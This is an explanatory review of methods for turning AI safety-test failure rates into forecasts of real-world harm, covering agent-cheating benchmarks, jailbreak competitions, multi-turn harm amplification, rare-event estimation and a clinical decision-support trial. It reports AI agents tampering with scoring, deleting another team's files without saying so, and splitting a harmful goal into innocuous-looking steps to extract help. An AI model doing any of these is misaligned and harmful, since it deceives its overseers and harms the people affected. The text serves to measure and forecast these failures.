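Some tests put models in situations chosen to bring out bad behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes one such test. It measures cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

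*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

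Gray Swan describes its test tasks as ordinary, but it wrote them to find out whether agents would cheat, so each one has to offer a way to cheat. Many real tasks may offer none. A company that runs a million agent tasks a year therefore can't conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in 628,000 of them. If 1% of the company's tasks had a comparable opening, the forecast would be 6,280 cases of cheating with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 1% is invented, and the company would have to estimate the real share from its own records.

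*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately adds ways to cheat to existing coding and command-line tasks, designed so that software can detect whether an agent used them. This avoids relying on unreliable judges, but it measures only how often agents cheat when given an opportunity. A forecast also needs an estimate of how often such opportunities arise in actual use.

Gray Swan's rates are also hard to apply to actual use because they are averages over 25 equally weighted scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that scenario made up half of a company's tasks, the model would cheat half the time, and if it never came up, the model might not cheat at all. Two models with similar scores could therefore rank in the opposite order in actual use. Models with the highest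 and lowest scores are safer to rank, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%.

The failure rate also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the basic prompt to 8.5% with one that listed forbidden behaviour and gave automatic failure as the penalty. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. A company that gives its agents strict rules should use a failure rate measured under those rules.

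The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is detected. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench. NIST cautions that its figures on cheating reflect what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

The harm from deliberate misuse may depend very little on the number of ordinary users. In November 2026, 4,508 people took part in a Gray Swan competition to break the safeguards of 26 models. They sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Hardly any of the messages that a chatbot receives are attacks, so multiplying its total messages by 2.8% would not give a meaningful estimate. Counting attackers is more useful. In the competition, 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once,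 with an average of 133 successes each. If 1,000 people a year attacked a chatbot with the same effort and skill, about 260 would succeed at least once, however many other users it had. That figure would probably be lower for a single product, since the participants had many models to try.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A test can also underestimate the failure rate, especially if it contains only single requests. Someone with a harmful goal can ask for one piece at a time, and each answer may look less dangerous than the finished plan. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) measures this with the HarmAmp benchmark.

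They started with harmful requests from existing benchmarks and kept or rewrote those whose goal needed more help than a web search provides, took at least three stages, and ended in something usable, such as working code. An AI model then turned each request into a plan, with about four steps on average, and people checked the plans. In one scenario, the user asks for a profile of a particular teenager, then for an invented friend who would appeal to that teenager, and finally for ways the friend could introduce drugs.

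In the test, another model played the user. It followed the plan and wrote each message based on the previous answers. Guo and colleagues compared the results with those from asking for the entire goal in one message.

| Model | Harmful when asked all at once | Harmful over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 132 (9.8%) | 114 of 132 (86.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 132 (0.8%) | 56 of 132 (42.4%) |
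| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 132 | 19 of 132 (14.4%) |

A conversation gives the model several chances to fail, but that explains only part of the increase. If Qwen3-4B failed independently on 0.8% of messages, about 3% of four-step conversations would contain a failure, compared with 42% in the test. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 35%, compared with 86%. Breaking up the goal must also have made the models more likely to help.

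A forecast based on single requests can therefore be far too low. Suppose the invented chatbot's 2% failure rate was measured on single requests, but half of the 20,000 risky conversations run over several messages and have a failure rate of 14%. The expected number of harmful answers or plans would be 10,000 × 0.02 + 10,000 × 0.14 = 1,600 instead of 400. With the other factors unchanged, the chatbot would cause 40 injuries instead of 10.

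HarmAmp's own rates can't be used directly in a forecast either. HarmAmp uses goals chosen to need several stages, and its simulated user never loses interest or changes its mind. Real users might give up sooner or find better ways to persuade the model.

In 13.2% of HarmAmp's scenarios, the main danger is scale, for example when a model adapts one fraudulent message for hundreds of targets. For these scenarios, the last factor in the chain has to be the average number of people harmed per acted-on failure, which can be greater than 1. If 99 of the 100 acted-on failures harm nobody and one harms 500 people, the average is 5 and the expected number of victims is 500.

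Because tests miss some dangers, Yu and colleagues propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That is reasonable for a test of single requests when real users hold long conversations, but not for a test like Gray Swan's, where every scenario is designed to elicit the failure and the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Before adding a margin, an evaluator has to work out whether the test is likely to understate or overstate the risk.

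### Counting severe harms separately

The chain so far counts all injuries equally, regardless of severity. A model's overall error rate can be a poor guide to its rate of serious errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions each. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported claim, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Untraceable citations were the most common problem.

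The models' overall error rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their serious error rates ranged from 10% to 16%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly on serious errors. A clinic that chose the model with the lowest overall error rate would mainly get better citations.

Allaf and Ozcan point out that the 13.0% isn't a forecast for ordinary use. They included something that doesn't exist, such as an invented treatment protocol, in 45 of the questions, and their scoring rules largely limited serious errors to those questions. If all 65 serious errors were among the 225 responses to those questions, the serious error rate for them was 29%. If one in 100 questions from actual users contained a false premise, we would expect about 3 such errors per 1,000 responses.

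The simplest way to include severity is to run a separate chain for each level of harm and publish all the totals. To combine them, an evaluator gives each level a weight and adds up the weighted counts:

weighted harm = (w₁ × n₁) + (w₂ × n₂) + …

where n₁ is the expected number of harms at the first level and w₁ is the weight of each. The choice of weights can decide which of two systems looks safer.

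| Expected per year | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 8 | 17 |
| Serious injuries | 2 | 1 |
| All injuries | 10 | 18 |
| Weighted total if one serious injury equals 5 minor ones | 18 | 22 |
| Weighted total if one serious injury equals 20 minor ones | 48 | 37 |

Chatbot A causes fewer injuries overall, but chatbot B causes fewer serious ones. Their total harm is equal if one serious injury counts as much as nine minor ones. Someone choosing between them therefore only needs to judge whether a serious injury is more or less than nine times as bad as a minor one.

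There is no standard set of weights. In their work on teenagers, Yu and colleagues asked experts to place four levels of need on a scale. The results were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the highest level counts ten times as much as the lowest nonzero level. In NOHARM, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Of the 36 benchmarks in the review that distinguished levels of severity, only 14 included a principled reason for their levels.

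The choice of weights can change how much severe incidents contribute to the total. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 1,468 of the incidents negligible, 1,373 minor, 618 significant and 121 severe. With weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for these levels, the severe incidents make up 24% of the weighted total. With weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, they make up 62%. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the real mix may be milder. The collection can't provide a harm rate because nobody knows how many agent runs it came from.

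Harms can also be weighted by their cost in money. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright claims might cost a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. They assumed 3.6 million requests a year, of which about 1% are jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The model failed 0.6% of the time on a benchmark of copyright jailbreaks, which would mean 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of these led to a legal penalty, there would be 0.43 penalties a year. At $31,591 each, the expected cost is about $13,600 a year. Yu and colleagues rounded the factors to orders of magnitude and got about $10,000.

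Yu and colleagues offer this as a rough illustration, and several of the factors don't quite measure what the calculation needs. The 1% covers all kinds of jailbreaks, so the calculation counts every jailbreak as a copyright request. If only one in 20 were a copyright request, the cost would fall to about $700. The 0.2% comes from comparing lawsuits with takedown notices. A copyright owner who sends a notice has already found the copy, whereas most owners will never see what a chatbot wrote in a private conversation.

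The figure for damages is probably too low because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average. The paper also gives $2.9 million for an award two standard deviations above the middle. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, these two figures imply an ordinary average of about $400,000 and an expected cost of about $175,000 a year. A few very severe cases can also make up most of the total harm to people, so a typical case is a poor substitute for the average.

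### How uncertain is the product?

An operator usually knows how many conversations its chatbot has, but the other four factors in the injury chain are estimates. Suppose an evaluator knows each of them to within a factor of 3, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, each factor then has a margin of plus or minus ln 3. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and the margins of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

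√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 × ln 3 = ln 9

The evaluator therefore knows the product to within about a factor of 9, so the forecast of 10 injuries could be anywhere from about 1 to 90. The range is this narrow because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If all four were too low by a factor of 3, the true number would be 81 times the forecast, or 810 injuries. Errors in the same direction are more likely when several estimates come from one source, such as a survey that left out the most vulnerable users.

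A better safety test doesn't narrow this range much, because even if the evaluator knew f perfectly, the other three factors would still leave the product uncertain by a factor of 6.7.

It is usually best to improve the least certain estimate first. Suppose the evaluator knows three factors to within a factor of 1.5, but the share of users who act on harmful answers only to within a factor of 10. The product of all four is then uncertain by a factor of about 11. Knowing the first three exactly would reduce that only to 10, while a study that measured the share to within a factor of 3 would reduce it to 3.7. For some AI products, the developer can also replace c and f with a single rate observed in real traffic, which removes one source of error.

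The uncertainty also raises the average. In the example with four factors, if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true number of injuries is equally likely to be above or below the forecast of 10. But it can easily be 50 above the forecast, and it can't be more than 10 below. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average over all plausible values is about 19, so an operator that sets aside money for compensation should plan for 19 injuries rather than 10.

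Relative comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot are more certain. If a new version has half the failure rate and nothing else changes, it will cause half as many injuries, whatever the values of the other factors. But the number of injuries avoided is still uncertain. The best estimate is 5 a year, and the true figure could be less than 1 or as high as 45.

Such a wide range is useful for some decisions but not others. An operator that would withdraw the chatbot only if it caused more than 200 injuries a year can keep it running, since even the top of the range is well below that. If the limit were 20, the forecast of 10 would not be enough to decide, and the operator would need better data on the most uncertain factor.

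## How can harms too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

If a chatbot answers a million requests a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it will give about one dangerous answer a day. A test of 1,000 responses will almost certainly find none. Under the rule of three, testers would need millions of responses to show that the rate is this low by counting failures. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how close a model comes to giving a dangerous answer, even when it doesn't give one.

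Most of their methods rely on some requests being much riskier than others. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a request is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A few requests with high elicitation probabilities may account for most of a deployment's risk.

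Two chatbots with the same expected count can differ a lot in how that risk is spread:

| One million requests | Every request has an elicitation probability of one in a million | Two requests have an elicitation probability of 50%, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful responses | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 75% |
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 0.0001% | 50% |
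| Chance of harm if someone sends that request ten times | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The riskiest request matters most when people can find and reuse it. Anyone who discovered one of the two bad requests in the right-hand column could get a harmful answer almost at will and tell others how. But the developer could remove all of that chatbot's risk by fixing its responses to those two requests, while the other chatbot has no particular request to fix.

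### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how risky the worst request in a much larger deployment will be.

The researchers start by estimating the elicitation probability of each test request. Sampling thousands of responses to each would take a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated how likely the model was to answer with exactly that sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, however small.

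They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests. The score separates tiny probabilities that would look identical on an ordinary scale. In a test of 1,000 requests, about one request in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. If S is the share of requests that score above ψ, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

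ln S = aψ + b

To forecast the riskiest of n requests, they extend the line to S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

and convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). (The paper prints the formula for ψ with the wrong sign in front of b.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line puts the elicitation probability that one request in 100 exceeds at one in a million, and the one that one request in 1,000 exceeds at one in 10,000. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

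| One request in | Has a score above | Which is an elicitation probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.41 to the score. This shrinks the probability's exponent by a third, from 10^−6 to 10^−4 and then to 10^−2.7.

The same line can help estimate the risk from individual requests and from a whole deployment. In a deployment of a million requests, the riskiest would have an elicitation probability of about 6.5%, and about ten would have one above 1.7%. To estimate the chance of at least one harmful response, Jones and colleagues draw a random elicitation probability for every request in a simulated deployment, using the test results for ordinary requests and the line for the rarest ones. In this example, the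 chance is a little over 70%. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected count of about 1.3 harmful responses, with the hundred riskiest requests accounting for about 60% of it. If the evaluators had taken only one response to each of their 1,000 test requests, they would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no harm.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should be of this type, but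 the main support is that the forecasts often work.

### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then treated small samples of these as tests and larger samples as deployments. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

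Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones, because the method gives no range of uncertainty.

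The straight-line method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the straight-line method leans towards overstating the risk, which is usually the safer mistake. Its advantage was larger in forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability. With tests of 1,000 requests, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the straight line and 4 for the bell curve. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects requests that are nowhere near producing harm, so it can be badly wrong about the few that are close.

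The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether each response contained a key piece of information. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting that information.

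The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular product, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions about subjects such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the forecast based on a bell curve. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

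The forecasts extended at most to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test. A popular chatbot receives billions of requests, so forecasting from a test of 1,000 would require extending the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight at that scale.

### Asking the same question many times

Another way to measure an elicitation probability is to send the same request repeatedly and count the failures. Broadwater calls this accelerated prompt stress testing, after tests that expose electronics to heat and vibration so that faults appear sooner. The model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random when raised, is the equivalent of heat.

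Raising the sampling temperature doesn't always raise the failure rate. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate hardly changed for three of the four models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. A forecast for a product should therefore use responses sampled at the temperature that product uses.

Broadwater argues that repeated sampling reveals risks that ordinary tests miss. With three responses to each of 90 prompts, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 responses to each of the same prompts, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. But the number of responses can't explain this gap, because a larger sample makes an average more precise but doesn't change its expected value. At a failure rate of 19.5%, Gemma should have failed about 53 times in the shorter test's 270 responses. It can have failed at most 12 times given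 its score, because each failure loses at least half a point. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the grading.

The forecasts for these two models also depend heavily on what counts as a failure, and repeated sampling cannot determine which definition a decision-maker needs.

Repeated sampling gives a separate elicitation probability for each request, which a single response can't provide. However, a request that produces no failures in 100 responses could still have an elicitation probability of up to 3%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, an October 2026 paper on a faster method, says that reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event takes about a million ordinary samples. An evaluator would have to repeat that sampling for every request.

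### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling needs far fewer responses. The idea is to sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers often, and then correct for how much more often it does so. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations away from refusal. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, the estimate from k responses is

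elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if a judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and the altered model gives it half the time. Among 1,000 responses from the altered model, about 500 will be harmful. Each harmful response gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 responses from the original model instead would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm.

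The method can go wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original has two harmful answers, A with a probability of 0.00006 and B with a probability of 0.00004, for a total of 0.0001. The altered model gives A half the time but B only once in 10,000 responses. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 responses won't include B, and the estimate will be about 0.00006, which is 40% too low. If B appears once, its weight is 0.00004/0.0001 = 0.4, and the estimate is about 0.00046, almost five times too high. The estimates are right on average, but an evaluator who makes only one will probably understate the risk and see no sign of a problem.

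Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, both on requests for harmful help and on tests of flattery and made-up facts. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which is a weak check for the rarest harms. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a sample of that size will contain no harmful responses 37% of the time. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, which a sample of that size can't confirm.

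Their most important result for forecasting is that the wording of a request can matter enormously. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an elicitation probability of about one in a million. For the riskiest rewrite, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", it was 19%. If users used the 25 rewrites equally often, that one alone would make the average probability at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original request.

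Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewrites. Evaluators may therefore learn very little about a topic from a precise estimate for one wording, and they need many wordings of each request as well as many responses.

Angell and colleagues also used the rewrites to predict the risk of the worst request in an unseen set, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so different wordings of the same request were usually in both halves. Predicting the risk of a topic the test never covered would be harder.

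### Even rarer events

Newer methods can estimate much smaller probabilities, but so far only on small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to make the event more likely while keeping the weights p/q stable. Their method doesn't need initial examples of the event, which are hard to get when the event is rare. They tested it on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 (2019), the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

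*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model rather than an altered one. While the model is still generating responses, the method shifts sampling effort towards the partial responses that are most informative about the rare event.

A method that fails on a rare event may estimate its probability as zero. Yang and colleagues tried the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores variations on a response step by step, and it found no occurrences of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. An evaluator who didn't know the true probabilities could easily conclude that the system was safe.

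Other methods tend to give estimates that are too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such a method could beat their own less biased one when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic harm is possible might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but someone who needs an expected count to weigh against a product's benefits should choose the less biased one.

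### Harm over whole conversations

The methods so far deal with single requests, but a harmful exchange may take several. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called C3LLM to estimate the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic response.

For each harmful goal, they generate 100 related but less harmful questions and link those that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A simulated conversation is a random sequence of these questions, often one that follows the links. They sample 50 conversations for each way of choosing the sequence, have another model judge the responses, and calculate an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations that turn catastrophic.

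These are the median intervals for cybercrime:

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak added | Questions chosen in light of the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0% to 7% |

The guarantee in Wang and colleagues' certified results covers only conversations drawn in the same way as those they tested. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when the questions took account of its refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random questions and jailbreaks. Neither model has a single failure rate per conversation that an operator could multiply by its number of users.

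Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The interval for Nova Premier matches what 50 conversations without a failure would give, and at its upper limit, 70,000 of every million such conversations would turn catastrophic. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

### Training models to fail predictably

If a forecast is unreliable, a developer can try to improve the forecasting method or change the model so that the existing method works. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) take the second approach with the straight-line forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

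They point out that the line can fail in two ways. The highest scores may follow a curve, or the deployment may contain a rare and risky kind of request that the test missed. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If each has an elicitation probability of 10%, they would produce about 10 harmful responses that the line would not predict.

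Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real requests, using WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had found forecasts too low only 34% of the time, but one model had generated all their requests for a given substance from the same set of instructions. Real users' requests are more varied, so developers can't count on the forecasts to overstate risk.

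Schwarzer and Niekum train a model to make it more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords in a game where the model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task with traps. Because these are squared errors, the typical error shrank by a factor of about 4 to 8.

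Training can make a model more predictable without making it safer. In an early version of the password game, training made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by letting the training change a score only in the direction that lowers risk. With that restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

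It is less clear how much the method adds to ordinary safety training. In the password game, training the model directly to reduce leaks improved the forecast by a factor of less than 6, far below 60. In the navigation task, ordinary training did as well as the new method. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't cover it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

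### When real requests differ from the test

Forecasting a deployment with any of these methods assumes that users' requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, explaining that they study what happens when the number of requests grows, not when the kind of request changes. Estimating each elicitation probability more accurately doesn't help if real users ask for different things.

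People who want a harmful answer will deliberately break the assumption. They reword a request after a refusal, and the results on paraphrases suggest that even an innocent change of wording can make a harmful answer thousands of times more likely. Once someone finds a request that works, others can copy it, so a request that was one in a million during testing might arrive thousands of times a day. When Schwarzer and Niekum made the forecast in the password game from the mildest kind of attack but used stronger kinds in the deployment, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the added error, but this required examples of the stronger attacks, which a developer may not have before release.

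One response is to state the share of hostile users explicitly rather than leave it implicit in the choice of test requests. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of a safety violation per turn when a given fraction of users are hostile. If 1% of requests come from hostile users and 2% of those get a harmful answer, compared with one in a million of all other requests, a million requests would produce about 201 harmful answers, 200 of them to hostile users. If the hostile share tripled, the total would rise to about 601. The forecast therefore changes nearly in proportion to the hostile share, which safety tests don't measure.

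New uses cause the same problem without bad intent. A company might connect a chatbot to its email or payment system after the developer has finished testing. Requests that were harmless in a chat window could then lead to actions that are hard to reverse. The developer won't find examples of this in past conversations, however many it samples.

These studies also don't show how accurate the forecasts would be for the most capable models of late 2026, particularly when those models work as agents over many steps. Angell and colleagues used small open models that don't reason before answering, Yang and colleagues used models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion. Jones and colleagues tested larger commercial models, but those were from 2024. Importance sampling requires access to a model's internals, so outside evaluators often can't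 use it on commercial models.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing test requests from past use or from a small trial release. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. The highest elicitation probability among recent requests would show how close the model had come to the unwanted behaviour, and developers could refit the line as people found new ways to use the model.

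## What has been measured in actual use?

Once people are using an AI system, its operator can count what goes wrong instead of forecasting it. Interpreting the count still requires a comparison, and few operators have published one. Two exceptions are Penda Health, which gave an AI assistant to half the clinicians in its Nairobi clinics, and Waymo, which compares its driverless taxis with human drivers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates from much larger volumes of chatbot use, but they haven't estimated what would have happened without the chatbots.

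### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The clinician sees a green tick if there is no apparent problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they can reject its advice.

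In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares 20,589 visits to these clinicians with 18,990 visits to clinicians without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

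These are the results for March and April 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
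| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

The error rates follow from the other two columns. For diagnosis, an NNT of 18.1 means 5.5 fewer errors per 100 visits. This is a 16.0% reduction, so the baseline error rate was about 35%.

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so using the tool in all of them would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors. The interval for the relative reduction implies a number needed to treat (NNT) between about 12 and 42, which corresponds to about 33,000 to 9,500 errors prevented a year. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics hardly changed the estimate.

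Physicians judged errors from written records, which could make the tool look better than it is. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The largest reduction in errors was for history and examination, where a physician reading the record can't tell whether a question was never asked or the answer wasn't written down.

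The physicians also agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would make the measured benefit too small, but a preference for longer notes would make it too large. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

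### Did patients do better?

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 61% didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That is 5 fewer per 1,000 in the AI group, but a simple 95% interval runs from 11 fewer to 1 more.

Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been more satisfied because they got medicines they didn't need.

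Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Each group had one death. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, though in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course. By the rule of three, finding no harms in 20,589 visits is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 6,900, or 58 harms a year across all of Penda's visits. This limit holds only if staff noticed and reported every harm.

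A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured the same tool's effect on patient outcomes. In 16 Penda clinics, 103 clinical officers worked with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

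Subtracting these rates gives 1.5 extra failures per 1,000 patients, an NNH of about 650. But when Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, they estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000, an NNT of 200. The 95% interval ran from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The estimate probably changed direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse whoever treats them, part of the difference found by simple subtraction comes from the clinics, not the tool. The adjusted estimate is more credible, so even in a randomised trial an evaluator can't always rely on subtracting one rate from the other.

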